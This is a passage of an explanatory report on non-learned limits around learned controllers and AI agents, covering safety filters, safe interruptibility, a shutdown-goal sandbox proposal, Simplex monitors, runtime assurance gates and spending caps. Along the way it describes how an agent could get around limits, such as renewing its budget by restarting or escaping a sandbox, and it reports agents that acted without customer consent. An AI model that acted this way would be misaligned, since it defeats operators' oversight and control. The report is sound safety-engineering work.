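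An agent can have such a reason even when its instructions are harmless. Conitzer quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", meaning that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to stay switched on. Conitzer also notes that money serves many different goals. A cap on spending or running time therefore restricts resources that would help with nearly any task.

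A backstop is attractive because it requires no claims about the agent's goals, but an engineer who relies on the agent's lack of motive is making such a claim. Removing the agent's permission to edit the file makes the claim unnecessary. If the agent needs some access, the operator can copy Ramsbottom and let the agent lower its own budget but not raise it.

A controller can also adapt to a limit that it cannot change. If it trains with the limit in place, it may learn to rely on the limit or get around it.

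### Learning with the limit in place

Researchers often train robots and vehicles behind a safety filter, a program that checks each action the controller proposes and replaces those it cannot show to be safe. Let s be the state of the machine, a the action that the policy proposes and φ the filter. The action that reaches the machine is

u = φ(s, a).

If the filter turns a safe proposal and a dangerous one into the same action u, the machine behaves identically in both cases and the policy receives the same reward, so training does not favor the safe proposal.

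Suppose a policy learns to run a compressor in a simulation where a high-pressure switch always stops the motor at 195 psi, and the reward depends only on keeping the tank full. A policy that stops the motor itself at 195 psi would earn the same reward as one that never stops the motor and relies on the switch. They would behave differently only if the switch's contacts welded shut after training had ended.

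Relying on the switch in this way would undo much of the protection it gives. In the earlier accident sum, adding a high-pressure switch lowered the expected rate to one accident in 10,000 years. If the policy always leaves the stopping to the switch, every failure of the switch becomes a demand on the relief valve, which fails one time in a hundred. A switch with a 10 percent average chance of failure and a yearly test sticks about 0.2 times a year, so the sum becomes

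0.2 per year × 0.01 = 0.002 per year,

or one accident in 500 years. That is twice the rate for an ordinary control loop with no high-pressure switch at all. The switch is no longer a backstop in this arrangement, because it has become the control loop.

Whether a policy learns to rely on its filter depends on how much reward it loses when the filter overrides it. Bezold and colleagues' reward penalized excess pressure, so training pushed their policy to avoid it. *FAITH* (2026), a method for training complex robots and other systems with many moving parts, leaves safety out of the task reward. Safety affects the policy only through the filter's changes to its actions, and the policy adapts to those changes as it trains.

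Even without a penalty for danger, a policy may learn to avoid triggering the filter if overrides hurt its performance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) trained a planner for a drifting car, with a filter that corrected the planned curves. At first the filter made heavy corrections, and the car still strayed so far from its path that the run ended early. Later the planner produced smoother curves that needed fewer corrections. It also learned faster and received more reward on average than a planner trained without the filter.

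*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes a similar effect in robots that compete against an opponent. A filter looks for a safe action close to the one the policy proposes, and uses a fallback if it finds none. Each policy learned to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoided unnecessary overrides. Each policy keeps the same filter in training and deployment, which the paper calls critical. The filter depends on a learned estimate of what is safe, so it is not a backstop in the strict sense.

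These results are encouraging about how often a filter has to act, but they do not show that the policy would be safe without one. A driver who rarely touches a crash barrier may still be driving at a speed that is only sensible because the barrier is there. To test whether the policy depends on the filter in this way, researchers could switch off the filter in simulation after training and count the dangerous actions.

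*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a strict filter, without any knowledge of it, can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. Many researchers had assumed that such a filter must limit a policy's eventual performance. The proof concerns the policy and filter working together, so it gives the developer no reason to think that the policy could do the job safely without the filter.

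### Interruptions and what an agent learns from them

A limit can also stop an agent partway through a task, and an agent trained under such interruptions might learn to avoid them. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour it would have learned without interruptions. They proved that Q-learning, a common method, has this property as long as the interruptions leave it enough chances to explore. Sarsa, a closely related method, needs to be modified first.

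Suppose an agent can do a job on a fast machine, which earns 10 points, or on a slow one, which earns 6. An operator stops half of the fast machine's jobs midway, and the agent earns nothing for those. Sarsa estimates the value of a choice from what happened next, including the stops, so it values the fast machine at 5 and learns to use the slow one. Q-learning estimates the value as if the agent will always take the best available action at the next step. Midway through a job, the best action is to continue, which is worth 10, so the agent keeps choosing the fast machine however often the operator stops it.

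The result depends on how the training program records an interruption. In this example, it records that the agent took the action "stop". If it instead recorded that the agent chose to continue and the job then failed, the interruption would look like a machine fault, and Q-learning would also value the fast machine at 5. Training through a safety filter is like the second case, because the policy learns how the machine and filter behave together. *FAITH* describes the combination as a single filtered system.

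Neither kind of learning is always better for safety. An agent that ignores interruptions has no learned motive to prevent them, but it also does not learn to stay away from the limit, so the limit must act more often. An agent that learns from interruptions may need fewer of them, but training rewards any method of avoiding them. For example, an agent that often hits a spending cap could learn to work more cheaply, as its operator wants, or it could learn to use services that the cap does not count. Either would make the cap act less often, so the operator can't tell from that alone which has happened.

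A developer could copy Trevithick's pair of valves by giving the agent an $80 working budget that it can see and learn from, and having the payment service enforce a separate $100 cap. If the agent rarely or never reaches the cap in training, it has little opportunity to learn to depend on it or work around it. The operator should then treat every payment the cap blocks as a fault to investigate. If the cap starts blocking payments every week, the agent has probably begun to use it as an ordinary control.

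### A safety valve in the AI's own goal

Conitzer proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. An AI with this goal has no reason to stop its limit from acting, the equivalent of holding a relief valve shut.

The practical design puts one sandbox, or closed computing environment, inside another. The AI works in the inner sandbox, which its makers deliberately leave weak enough that any dangerous ability would let the AI escape. Between the two is a simple, fast shutdown button. The outer sandbox is as hard to escape as they can make it. If unrestricted web access would be dangerous, for example, the makers could set up a public web page that opens the inner sandbox, or shuts down the AI at once, when anyone visits it. An AI that gained such access would have an immediate way to get what it wanted. Puzzles about other people's thoughts could be used in the same way for the ability to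 manipulate people.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that nobody would ever create a dangerous AI under this scheme. It rests on four assumptions about every dangerous combination of abilities:

- Some lower level of ability is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- The makers will build and finish testing an AI between that level and the dangerous one before they build anything stronger.
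- That AI will escape and press the button immediately.
- The makers will then stop creating stronger AI.

The proof follows because the makers would have met the weaker AI first and stopped there. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong and offers the proof mainly to make them explicit. The second assumption marks a large difference from a relief valve. Pressure in a tank rises continuously, so it must reach the valve's set pressure before it can go higher. An AI's abilities can jump from one version to the next, and may skip the level that opens the inner sandbox, so that no one ever tests an AI at that level.

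The independence premise bears on the proposal's third assumption. A relief valve's spring has no connection to whatever made the pressure switch fail, but the AI's wish to be shut down comes from the same training and instructions as its other goals, so one error can damage both. In Conitzer's example, earlier training has taught the AI to complete every objective it receives, so it might delay its shutdown until it has finished its secondary task, possibly making major changes to the world along the way. An AI that came to value its own survival would be both more dangerous and less willing to press the button.

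In the accident sum with a beta factor, β would be the fraction of dangerous failures whose cause also removes the AI's wish to be shut down. Nobody has measured β. It could be close to 1 for failures that begin with a badly learned goal, and the shutdown goal would then add almost no protection. Conitzer has in mind a different accident, in which the AI is more capable than its makers expected but has learned its goals correctly, so it would still want to be shut down.

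If the outer sandbox's strength does not depend on the AI's goals, it can still contain the AI when the shutdown goal has failed. But the AI must communicate with people to be useful, and a persuasive one might get somebody to let it out. Conitzer presents the shutdown goal as an addition to other safeguards, which is reasonable as long as nobody weakens the others because of it.

Even an AI that correctly learned a shutdown goal could cause harm if it reached the button only after years of work, when people might have come to depend on it. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves, so that any shutdown comes early.

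The fourth assumption concerns the makers, who have the same kind of motive as the steam crews. An AI that keeps switching itself off does no work, and its owners could get more out of it by strengthening the inner sandbox a little after each shutdown. Conitzer warns that doing this without first studying what happened would make the safeguard pointless. Each change would raise the level of ability at which the AI shuts itself off, much as locomotive crews raised the pressure at which the valve opened by tightening its spring.

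## Non-learned limits around learned controllers of machinery

Learned controllers already run some industrial equipment, usually with the plant's older protections still in place. Machinery is a good place to test the argument for backstops, because engineers can measure what a machine can do and list the few settings its controller can change.

### A learned controller for compressed air

Bezold and colleagues based their compressor simulation on a tool factory with about 5 cubic metres of air storage and three 30-kilowatt compressors, two of them variable-speed. The policy's inputs are the pressure, each compressor's current output and a forecast of air demand for up to the next 25 seconds. It chooses setpoints, or target outputs, for the compressors, and simpler controllers on the machines carry them out.

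The factory's air system has an upper pressure limit of 8 bar, and the policy learned to stay below it only through the pressure penalty in its reward. The policy never ran the real compressors; the researchers compared it with the factory's installed controller in simulation, using air demand they had recorded at the factory. They report results for only one day, on which the policy used about 4 percent less energy and kept the pressure below 8 bar.

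The saving came from running at a lower average pressure, which also leaves more room below the limit. But one good day is little evidence about rare failures. To show with 95 percent confidence that the policy exceeds the limit less than once in ten years, the factory would need about 30 years of running without an incident. With a relief valve that can pass the combined output of all three compressors, the factory would not have to wait that long. The policy would then affect the tank's safety mainly through how often it made the valve open.

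### A distillation column and a gas platform

A learned controller has run part of a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022. The plant, now owned by ENEOS Materials, uses a distillation column to purify butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automation had not done this well.

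Yokogawa, which makes control equipment, used a simulator of the plant to train a reinforcement-learning program for the job. Engineers then checked the program against past and live operating data (Yokogawa, 2022). For six months, operators reviewed the program's recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article that Yokogawa sponsored.

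The program controlled the valves directly only after this. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the AI model "was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits restricted what the program could do, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. An interlock is a fixed rule that blocks an action or stops equipment unless certain conditions hold. Operators could also switch the program off and return to conventional control.

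The program's first long test lasted 35 days, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Over the following year it used about 40 percent less steam than manual control had. It has now run for more than four years, and Sakura reports no problems related to the model.

These results come from the companies that built and use the system. They are good evidence that the learned controller works, but weaker evidence about the limits around it. An interlock that has never been needed will show no failures even if it is broken, just as a stuck relief valve can go unnoticed on a compressor whose pressure switch has never failed. Control Global does not report how often the limits or interlocks had to act.

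In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's staff say they weren't worried about the program because they could stop it. Yet during the 35-day test, operators phoned one of them several times to ask whether they were allowed to stop it. The program was moving the valves in ways the operators had never thought of. A person who sees a learned controller do something strange may not know whether it is a fault or an improvement, and may lose time finding out, whereas an interlock acts automatically.

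Some of the plant's protections might also fail from the same cause as the learned controller, because Yokogawa ran the controller through an integrated control system that includes interlocks. The emergency shutdown devices that work alongside that system may be more independent.

*Reinforcement Learning Supervisory Control with Fuzzy-Logic Reward for Multistage Gas Compression* (Torraca Neto, Giraldo and colleagues, 2026) shows a learned controller pushing against limits that the protections do not enforce. The study simulated an offshore platform that separates carbon dioxide from natural gas and compresses both. The learned policy makes small, bounded changes to one flow target and four pressure targets, which conventional controllers then track. The researchers left the safety logic unchanged, as well as the protection against surge, a violent reversal of flow that can wreck a compressor.

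After a sudden increase in incoming gas, the policy kept pressures and flows closer to their targets than fixed setpoints did, with about 54 percent less total error. But its aggressive early corrections heated the compressors, and one stage of the carbon dioxide compressor exceeded its temperature limit more often. The temperature limits were penalties in the reward, much like the pressure penalty in the factory study, and the unchanged logic could guarantee only the limits it already enforced. Training runs lasted 300 simulated seconds and the test disturbance came at 400, so the policy may not have encountered such a disturbance in training. Torraca Neto and colleagues conclude that the system needs additional safety mechanisms.

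### The Simplex architecture

An interlock usually stops something. A machine that has to keep moving needs another controller to take over, and engineers often provide one with the Simplex architecture. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered this design, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simpler fallback, and a monitor that chooses between them. In its full form, the cycle works like this:

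1. The learned controller reads the state of the machine and proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to by the next check.
3. If the fallback could still keep the machine safe from that predicted state, the action goes ahead.
4. If it could not, the fallback takes control immediately.
5. When the fallback has brought the machine back to a comfortably safe state, the monitor returns control to the learned controller.

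The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the machine safe. Suppose the factory's three compressors together deliver 15 cubic metres of free air a minute. If nobody draws air, the pressure in the 5-cubic-metre store rises by 3 bar a minute, or 0.05 bar a second. The fallback is to stop all three compressors, which takes 4 seconds. The pressure can rise another 0.2 bar in that time, so the recoverable region ends at 7.8 bar, below the 8-bar limit.

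The monitor checks every 5 seconds, and full output adds 0.25 bar between checks. If the tank is at 7.6 bar and the policy selects full output, the monitor predicts 7.85 bar and stops the compressors. If the policy selects half output, the monitor predicts about 7.73 bar and allows the action. A monitor that acted only once the gauge showed 8 bar would be too late.

Nesti and colleagues built a faster example, a rod hinged to the end of a motor-driven arm that must keep the rod balanced upright. A small neural network normally drives the motor, and the fallback is a simple formula from classical control theory. The state x consists of two angles and the speeds at which they are changing. The researchers approximated the recoverable region as

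xᵀPx < 1,

where P is a table of numbers that they calculated in advance. The left-hand side is 0 when the rod is perfectly balanced and approaches 1 near the edge of the region. At 1 the fallback takes over, and the network regains control only when the value has fallen to 0.1. Without this gap, the two controllers might alternate rapidly. In one test a push sent the rod towards a fall under the network's control. The monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the rod and then handed it back.

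Their monitor checks the current state but does not predict the next one. The researchers acknowledge that a guarantee requires this prediction, because a single bad command could move the rod from inside the region to a point from which it cannot be recovered. They left it out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the region was cautious, and the problem never arose in their experiments. The demonstration is therefore good evidence for the design but not a proof.

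The estimate of the region matters as much as the fallback. If engineers make the estimate too large, the fallback will sometimes take over too late to help. If they make it too small, the machine will run under the fallback much of the time and benefit little from the learned controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the description of this region as a constraint on any safe switching rule.

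### When a safe fallback exists

The fifth premise of the argument requires the backstop's action to leave the system safe. For a workshop compressor, stopping the motor or venting air is enough. The tools stop working, but the compressor can safely stay in that state indefinitely. Neither action would be enough if the compressor supplied breathing air to a diver, because the diver could be left without air.

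*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) states the requirement precisely for autonomous vehicles. The machine must start within a set of states S, and from every state in S the safety program must be able to find a safe action that keeps the machine in S. Taking such an action at every step keeps the machine safe for as long as it runs. In the compressor example, S contains the states from which stopping all three machines keeps the pressure at or below 8 bar.

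For a car whose fallback is to brake, S depends on speed. A car moving at speed v can stop before an obstacle only if its distance d satisfies

d ≥ v · t + v²/(2a),

where t is the reaction time and a the deceleration. At 30 metres a second, with a reaction time of a tenth of a second and a dry-road deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 67 metres. On ice, with a deceleration of 1.5, it needs about 303. A monitor that assumed a dry road would allow the car to continue long after braking could no longer prevent a collision.

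A full stop can also be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing or in fast traffic. The earlier design that Bansal and colleagues extended could override the learned system only with a full stop. Their safety program first reports the violated constraint to the learned system and requests another action. It overrides the learned system only if the second proposal also fails, which should reduce needless stops.

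Other machines have fallbacks that work only for a while. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) includes hovering among its examples of fallbacks, but a drone can hover only until its battery runs down, so a complete fallback must end in a landing. The balanced rod cannot rest upright, so it needs continuous control. At the Yokkaichi plant, the fallback for the two valves is conventional control, which used to rely on operators making frequent adjustments. They may be less practised at this after four years of automation.

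Nesti and colleagues' second machine, a small rover that drives along corridors, shows how a fallback can depend on the controller it is meant to restrain. A laser rangefinder measures the rover's distance from walls and obstacles. As the rover approaches one, the safety program limits its speed to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1, and finally stops it until a person allows it to continue. The researchers chose these speed limits by experiment because the wheels slid on the floor. To check the forward distances, they drove the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres a second, and it stopped in time.

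They made the sideways distances smaller because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger ones would have caused many needless stops. They considered this acceptable partly because the network's commands could not exceed 1 metre a second. In a later test they simulated an attack that doubled those commands, which removed part of the justification for the smaller distances. The safety program reduced the speed several times and the rover completed the course, which is encouraging. A speed cap enforced by the safety program would have restored the missing justification.

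### A force on a disc and a number in a computer

The tank's air presses directly on a relief valve's disc, so the valve needs no reading of the pressure and no prediction of what the compressor will do. A Simplex monitor needs both, and so does a safety filter. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the factory's tank, h could be 8 bar minus the pressure. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) gives the condition that an action u must satisfy as

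h(f̂(x, u)) − c ≥ (1 − γ) · h(x).

Here x is the current state and f̂(x, u) is the model's prediction of the next state. The number γ, with 0 < γ ≤ 1, determines how quickly the machine may approach its limit. The margin c allows for errors in the model. If the proposed action fails the test, the filter substitutes the closest action that passes.

Suppose γ is 0.2 and the tank is at 7.5 bar, so h is 0.5. With no margin, h must be at least 0.4 after the next step, so the pressure may rise by only 0.1 bar. The policy commands full output, which would raise the pressure by 0.25 bar in 5 seconds, so the filter reduces the output to 40 percent. With a margin of 0.05 bar, the filter allows a rise of only 0.05 bar and reduces the output to 20 percent.

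The margin protects the tank only if it is at least as large as the model's error. If the factory adds a fourth compressor of the same size and nobody updates the model, the pressure can rise by an extra 0.08 bar each step, which is more than the margin. A relief valve may also be too small for the new compressor, but it still opens at the right pressure.

Errors in measuring the present state are a separate problem. If the sensor reads 0.3 bar too low, a filter that keeps the reading at 8 bar allows 8.3 bar in the tank. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) notes that estimates of a machine's state "inevitably carry error", sometimes a great deal. Designers can tighten the filter's condition to allow for this if they know how large the error can be. The maximum error is hard to know when a neural network produces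 the estimate, because gaps in the network's training data can cause errors of unknown size (*ATOM-CBF*, 2025).

A filter that relies on a learned estimate loses much of its value as a backstop. Zheng and colleagues point out that if a vision network misses a pedestrian, the reasoning that follows can be formally correct but based on a false picture of the world. Nesti and colleagues avoided this problem on their rover by giving the camera images only to the learned controller. The safety program used only the laser distances, which it could process without a neural network.

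Safety filters are still necessary, because many hazards, such as a pedestrian in a car's path, exert no force that could trigger a mechanical safeguard in time. A filter can also act before a limit is reached and take several quantities into account at once. Where a physical backstop is possible, as it is for pressure, a plant can use the filter for everyday control and keep the valve for when the filter's model or sensor is wrong.

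### Why repeated proposals can defeat a check

Some learned controllers propose more than one action. A language-model planner may try again after a rejection, and other programs generate many candidates and use the best one that passes. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show that such repeated proposals can defeat a check that looks reliable. In their terms, a generator, which can be any program, proposes actions, and a gate checks each proposal and either lets it through or engages a fallback.

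Suppose that the gate judges each proposal from a noisy measurement and wrongly admits an unsafe one 5 percent of the time. The generator proposes ten different unsafe actions in turn, and the machine carries out the first one that the gate admits. If the gate's errors are independent, it rejects all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. An unsafe action therefore gets through about 40 percent of the time. With 50 proposals the figure is about 92 percent. For an error rate α and k proposals, the general formula is

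1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.

The generator does not need to be looking for a weakness. It only has to keep trying, which is how many planners normally work.

The figures depend on how the gate's errors are related. If the gate errs on either all ten proposals or none, the chance of a wrong admission stays at 5 percent however often the generator tries. If it never errs on more than one of the ten, the chance is 50 percent. Correlated errors lower the risk here because a single wrong admission is enough to cause harm, and repeating the same mistake adds no further risk. They raise the risk in a group of safety layers, where an accident happens only if every layer fails.

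Bansal and colleagues' safety program also allows a second proposal, but this does not weaken their proof because they assume that the check never approves an unsafe action. If the check approved unsafe actions 5 percent of the time, two independent attempts would raise the risk of approving one to almost 10 percent.

### Certifying the whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues solve this by having the gate decide which actions to allow without relying on the generator's proposals. Suppose the gate measures the pressure in the factory's tank as between 7.4 and 7.6 bar. It works out the highest compressor output that would be safe at 7.6 bar and allows anything up to that level. The same limit applies to every proposal, even if the generator submits a hundred. An unsafe proposal can pass only if the pressure was really above 7.6 bar, and submitting more proposals does not make that more likely.

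Let Â be the set of actions that the gate allows at a given step. The important probability is now the chance that Â contains any unsafe action at all. "Unsafe" here has a technical meaning: the engineers cannot certify that the action respects the limit and leaves the fallback able to work. Wan and colleagues prove that, for the worst possible generator,

P(the machine carries out an unsafe proposal) = P(Â contains an unsafe action).

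The proof has two parts. First, the machine carries out a proposal only if it belongs to Â, so it can carry out an unsafe action only when Â contains one. Second, suppose a generator has access to the machine's true state and everything in Â, and proposes an unsafe action whenever Â contains one. No real generator can do worse, so a gate that is safe against this one is safe against all of them.

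A second result covers a whole run of T steps. Whatever the generator does, the probability that the machine ever breaks its limit is at most

Γ + Σₜ εₜ + η.

Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the gate's estimated range. εₜ is the chance that, at step t, the gate's calculation allows an action that is unsafe for some state in that range. η is the chance that the engineers' design argument fails, for example because the fallback does not work as expected.

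The εₜ terms can easily become the largest part of the total. A gate that acts every 5 seconds makes 17,280 decisions a day. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of a calculation error, the terms add up to about 1.7 percent a day. If Γ and η are each 0.1 percent for the same day, the bound is about 1.9 percent. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed, deterministic calculation, such as comparing the proposed output with a ceiling. Every εₜ is then zero, and the bound falls to 0.2 percent.

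The estimated range must cover all the measured quantities together. A common mistake is to give each quantity its own 95 percent range. With 13 quantities whose errors are independent, all 13 fall within their ranges only about 51 percent of the time.

None of the three terms depends on what the generator has learned, so a developer can retrain it or replace it mid-run without changing the bound. A worse generator makes the machine use its fallback more often, which reduces performance but not safety. This is a mathematical version of the claim that a limit can hold whatever the controller has learned. The classical Simplex guarantee is a special case with one proposal at each step, a perfectly known state and a fixed switching rule, so only the η term remains.

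### What the proof assumes

The result depends on the no-bypass condition. In Wan and colleagues' version, the machine carries out a proposal if it belongs to Â and engages the fallback otherwise, and the generator has no other route to the machine. In Nesti and colleagues' balancing machine, the neural network likewise ran in a separate software environment with no direct access to the sensors or the motor, and every command passed through the safety program.

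The gate must also never skip its check because of something the generator reports. It may use the generator's suggestions to remove actions from Â, since this cannot make the set less safe. But if the gate skips its check whenever the generator reports high confidence, a generator that always reports high confidence is never checked.

A relief valve depends on a weaker condition than a software filter does, because it acts on the air in the tank rather than on commands. If a technician starts a compressor with a switch on the machine itself, the command bypasses any software filter, but the air still goes into the tank, where the valve can release it.

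The proof also assumes a fallback. Wan and colleagues do not explain how to find the actions from which a machine can recover, or how to show that its fallback works. They represent the remaining doubt by η, which could be large for a machine with no good fallback.

Finally, the estimated range has to be reliable for every controller. Some statistical methods set the range from records of one controller's normal operation. A new controller might take the machine into conditions where the sensors are less accurate and the old range is no longer valid. A developer can therefore replace the controller without a new safety argument only if the range is based on properties of the sensors and the machine, such as a known maximum measurement error.

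The first result shows exactly when a gate keeps out unsafe proposals, while the second gives only an upper limit on the probability of harm. The actual probability may be lower, because an action that engineers cannot certify may still be harmless.

### States that the sensors cannot tell apart

A gate's decisions are limited by the information it receives. Suppose ice has blocked the narrow pipe to the pressure sensor, which reads 7.5 bar whether the tank is at 7.5 bar or 12. Running the compressors is safe in the first case and dangerous in the second, but a gate that relies only on this sensor will allow it just as often in both.

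Wan and colleagues turn this into a general rule. Let x and x′ be two states of a machine, and let a be an action that is safe in x but unsafe in x′. Three quantities describe the gate's position:

- ᾱ is an upper limit on the chance that, in state x′, the gate's set contains an unsafe action.
- β is the largest acceptable chance that, in state x, the gate refuses the safe action a.
- δ measures how well the gate's information distinguishes the two states. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if the gate can always tell them apart.

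The rule is

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

In state x the gate allows a with probability at least 1 − β. Changing the state to x′ can lower that probability by at most δ, so the gate allows a in x′ with probability at least 1 − β − δ. But a is unsafe in x′, so this probability cannot exceed ᾱ, and therefore 1 − β − δ ≤ ᾱ.

With the frozen sensor, δ is 0. If the gate is to allow normal running at least 95 percent of the time, β can be at most 0.05, so ᾱ must be at least 0.95. More readings from the same sensor do not help. A slightly informative sensor helps only a little. If δ is 0.1 and the accepted risk is 1 percent, the gate must still refuse the safe action at least 89 percent of the time.

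The rule applies to every gate, however sophisticated its program, and to any type of sensor or pattern of sensor errors. A machine with poor sensors can still be safe if the gate allows only actions that are safe in both states and engages the fallback when there are none. With the frozen sensor, the gate would probably have to stop the compressors, which would cut off the factory's air supply.

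Designers can also make the dangerous state impossible. A working relief valve that keeps the tank below 9 bar prevents the 12-bar case, so the gate no longer has to distinguish that case from normal running. The valve can do this because it does not depend on the blocked pipe.

Both of Wan and colleagues' results concern a machine with a single gate. Suppose each of the factory's three compressors has its own gate, which allows that compressor to raise the pressure by 0.1 bar. If the gates operate independently, the pressure can rise by 0.3 bar in one step, even though every gate has worked correctly. Designers can avoid this by sending all three compressors' commands through one gate. This is easy with three machines in one room, but harder when a controller has hundreds of channels.

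## Limits on the money, computing and time an AI agent uses

An agent's language model calls, web searches and rented servers all cost money, so a limit on the account that pays for them can govern several channels at once. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, writes that an unattended agent "has no natural stopping point on cost" and may retry a failing test until morning. How well a limit stops such an agent depends largely on where the operator places it.

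### Seven places for a limit

Most providers charge for language models by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. An operator can set a limit in tokens, dollars or seconds, and can place it anywhere from the agent's instructions to the electrical outlet that powers the computer.

| Place | What it measures | When it acts | What it shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
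| Instruction in the prompt | Tokens or dollars, as shown to the model | When the model follows it | The model itself |
| Counter in the agent's program | Usage that the program can see and price | Usually between steps | The program, its memory and its bugs |
| Gateway | Requests that pass through it | Before or after each request | Often the price list and the operator |
| Provider's cap | Usage that the provider has priced | Between requests, or minutes later | The account and its passwords |
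| Prepaid balance | Charges already deducted | Some time after the money runs out | The account and its passwords |
| Operating-system quota | Processor time, memory and programs on one computer | While the program runs | The computer |
| Power supply | Running time or electricity on one machine | When the switch opens | The building |

An instruction in the prompt is the weakest of these limits. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that gives the model a countdown of its remaining tokens, and calls the budget a "soft hint, not a hard cap". The model may exceed the budget if stopping would be more disruptive than finishing.

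Instructions can also fail under pressure. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) tested airline booking agents that had to get an explicit "yes" from the customer before changing anything. With cooperative simulated customers, an agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5 obeyed the rule in all 50 tasks. When the customers replied "just do it and stop asking", the same agent made changes without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs, and an agent based on gpt-4.1 did so in 13 of 50. This rule was about consent, but a task that needs more money than the budget allows could put similar pressure on an agent told to limit its spending.

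A counter in the agent's program can enforce a limit without relying on the model to follow it. Docker's *Budget* describes one that limits cost, tokens and working time. Sub-agents assigned to the same budget share one allowance, because separate allowances would let a run multiply its budget by starting more agents. But the counter is kept only in the program's memory, so restarting the program resets it to zero, even if the agent resumes the same conversation. An agent with permission to restart the program could therefore renew its own budget. The counter also adds nothing to the cost total for a model's use if the program has no price for that model.

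A gateway is a separate program that forwards the agent's requests. If only the gateway holds the passwords for paid services, the agent can reach those services only through the gateway, which satisfies the no-bypass condition for them.

A provider's cap runs on the provider's computers, so faults in the agent's program can't affect it. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a cap that the company's system checks before each model request. The request that crosses the limit still finishes, so a session capped at 50 cents might stop at 53. Other caps take longer to act. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* describes a delay of about 10 minutes, and the customer must pay for any excess. OpenAI's *Spend limits* also describes a delay, but one that should lead to only a slight excess.

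Someone can delete a provider's spending cap, or it can expire. OpenAI's *Spend Limit* shows that a single request with an administrator's key deletes an organisation's limit, so the agent must never have that key. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, Google's caps lift automatically at the start of each month and the paused services resume. If an agent is still retrying a failed task then, it starts spending again.

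Providers can also change what a cap does. Willison (2024) welcomed a new OpenAI project limit that would reject requests once a project had spent its monthly budget. A post in the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* quotes OpenAI's later description of the budget as a "soft" threshold that did not stop requests. OpenAI now offers hard limits again, and its *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* distinguishes them from alerts, which only notify the customer. An operator who tested the limit in 2024 could later have lost that protection without changing anything.

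A prepaid balance is a firm limit on an agent's spending only if the provider refuses credit. OpenAI warns customers not to rely on the balance to stop spending instantly, because usage during a delay can make it negative. The forum post *$563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account* describes an extreme case, though it is only one customer's account of a billing dispute.

An operating system can limit processor time and memory from outside the agent's program, and can stop the program mid-calculation. But a call to a model on a provider's servers uses almost no local processor time, so local quotas do little to limit such calls. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies the operating-system approach to agents. Each agent runs as a process with its own permissions, and its budget is part of a hierarchy that includes any agents it starts.

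A timer that cuts a machine's power can limit computing without using prices or token counts. If a machine with eight processors loses power after six hours, it cannot have used more than 48 processor-hours. Like a relief valve, the timer works whatever the software is doing. It has no effect on computers elsewhere, though, so any servers the agent has rented over the internet keep running.

### How 63 overruns happened

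Khan's catalogue gives some idea of how AI agents overspend. Khan searched fault reports from agent projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Each project had at least 1,000 stars (user endorsements) and either a budget setting or a fault report about runaway spending. Khan found 167 candidates and kept 110. Of these, 63 were confirmed overruns, 28 were developers' acknowledgements that a limit was missing or broken, 14 were requests for a budget feature, and 5 were borderline.

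A second person classified the reports without seeing Khan's labels, using a slightly different set of categories, and the two agreed on 89 percent. They disagreed most about whether a report was a complaint or a request for a new feature, so the figure of 63 is somewhat uncertain.

Because Khan selected reports of failures, the catalogue gives no failure rate. It also leaves out private incidents and products whose fault reports are not public. Khan separately examined 20 popular projects without filtering for spending problems and found relevant reports in 12. Overspending therefore seems widespread, but the sample doesn't show how often a given agent overspends.

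Khan sorted all 110 reports by mechanism, including those that were not confirmed overruns. Retry loops were the most common mechanism, with 27 reports. Another 22 concerned missing or wrong cost figures, and 13 involved conversations that kept growing, so each request cost more than the last. In 12, the software had no budget feature, and in 11, the problem arose when an agent delegated work to others. The rest concerned stored data, images, or settings that the software silently ignored. The two classifiers agreed only moderately on these groups, so the counts are rough.

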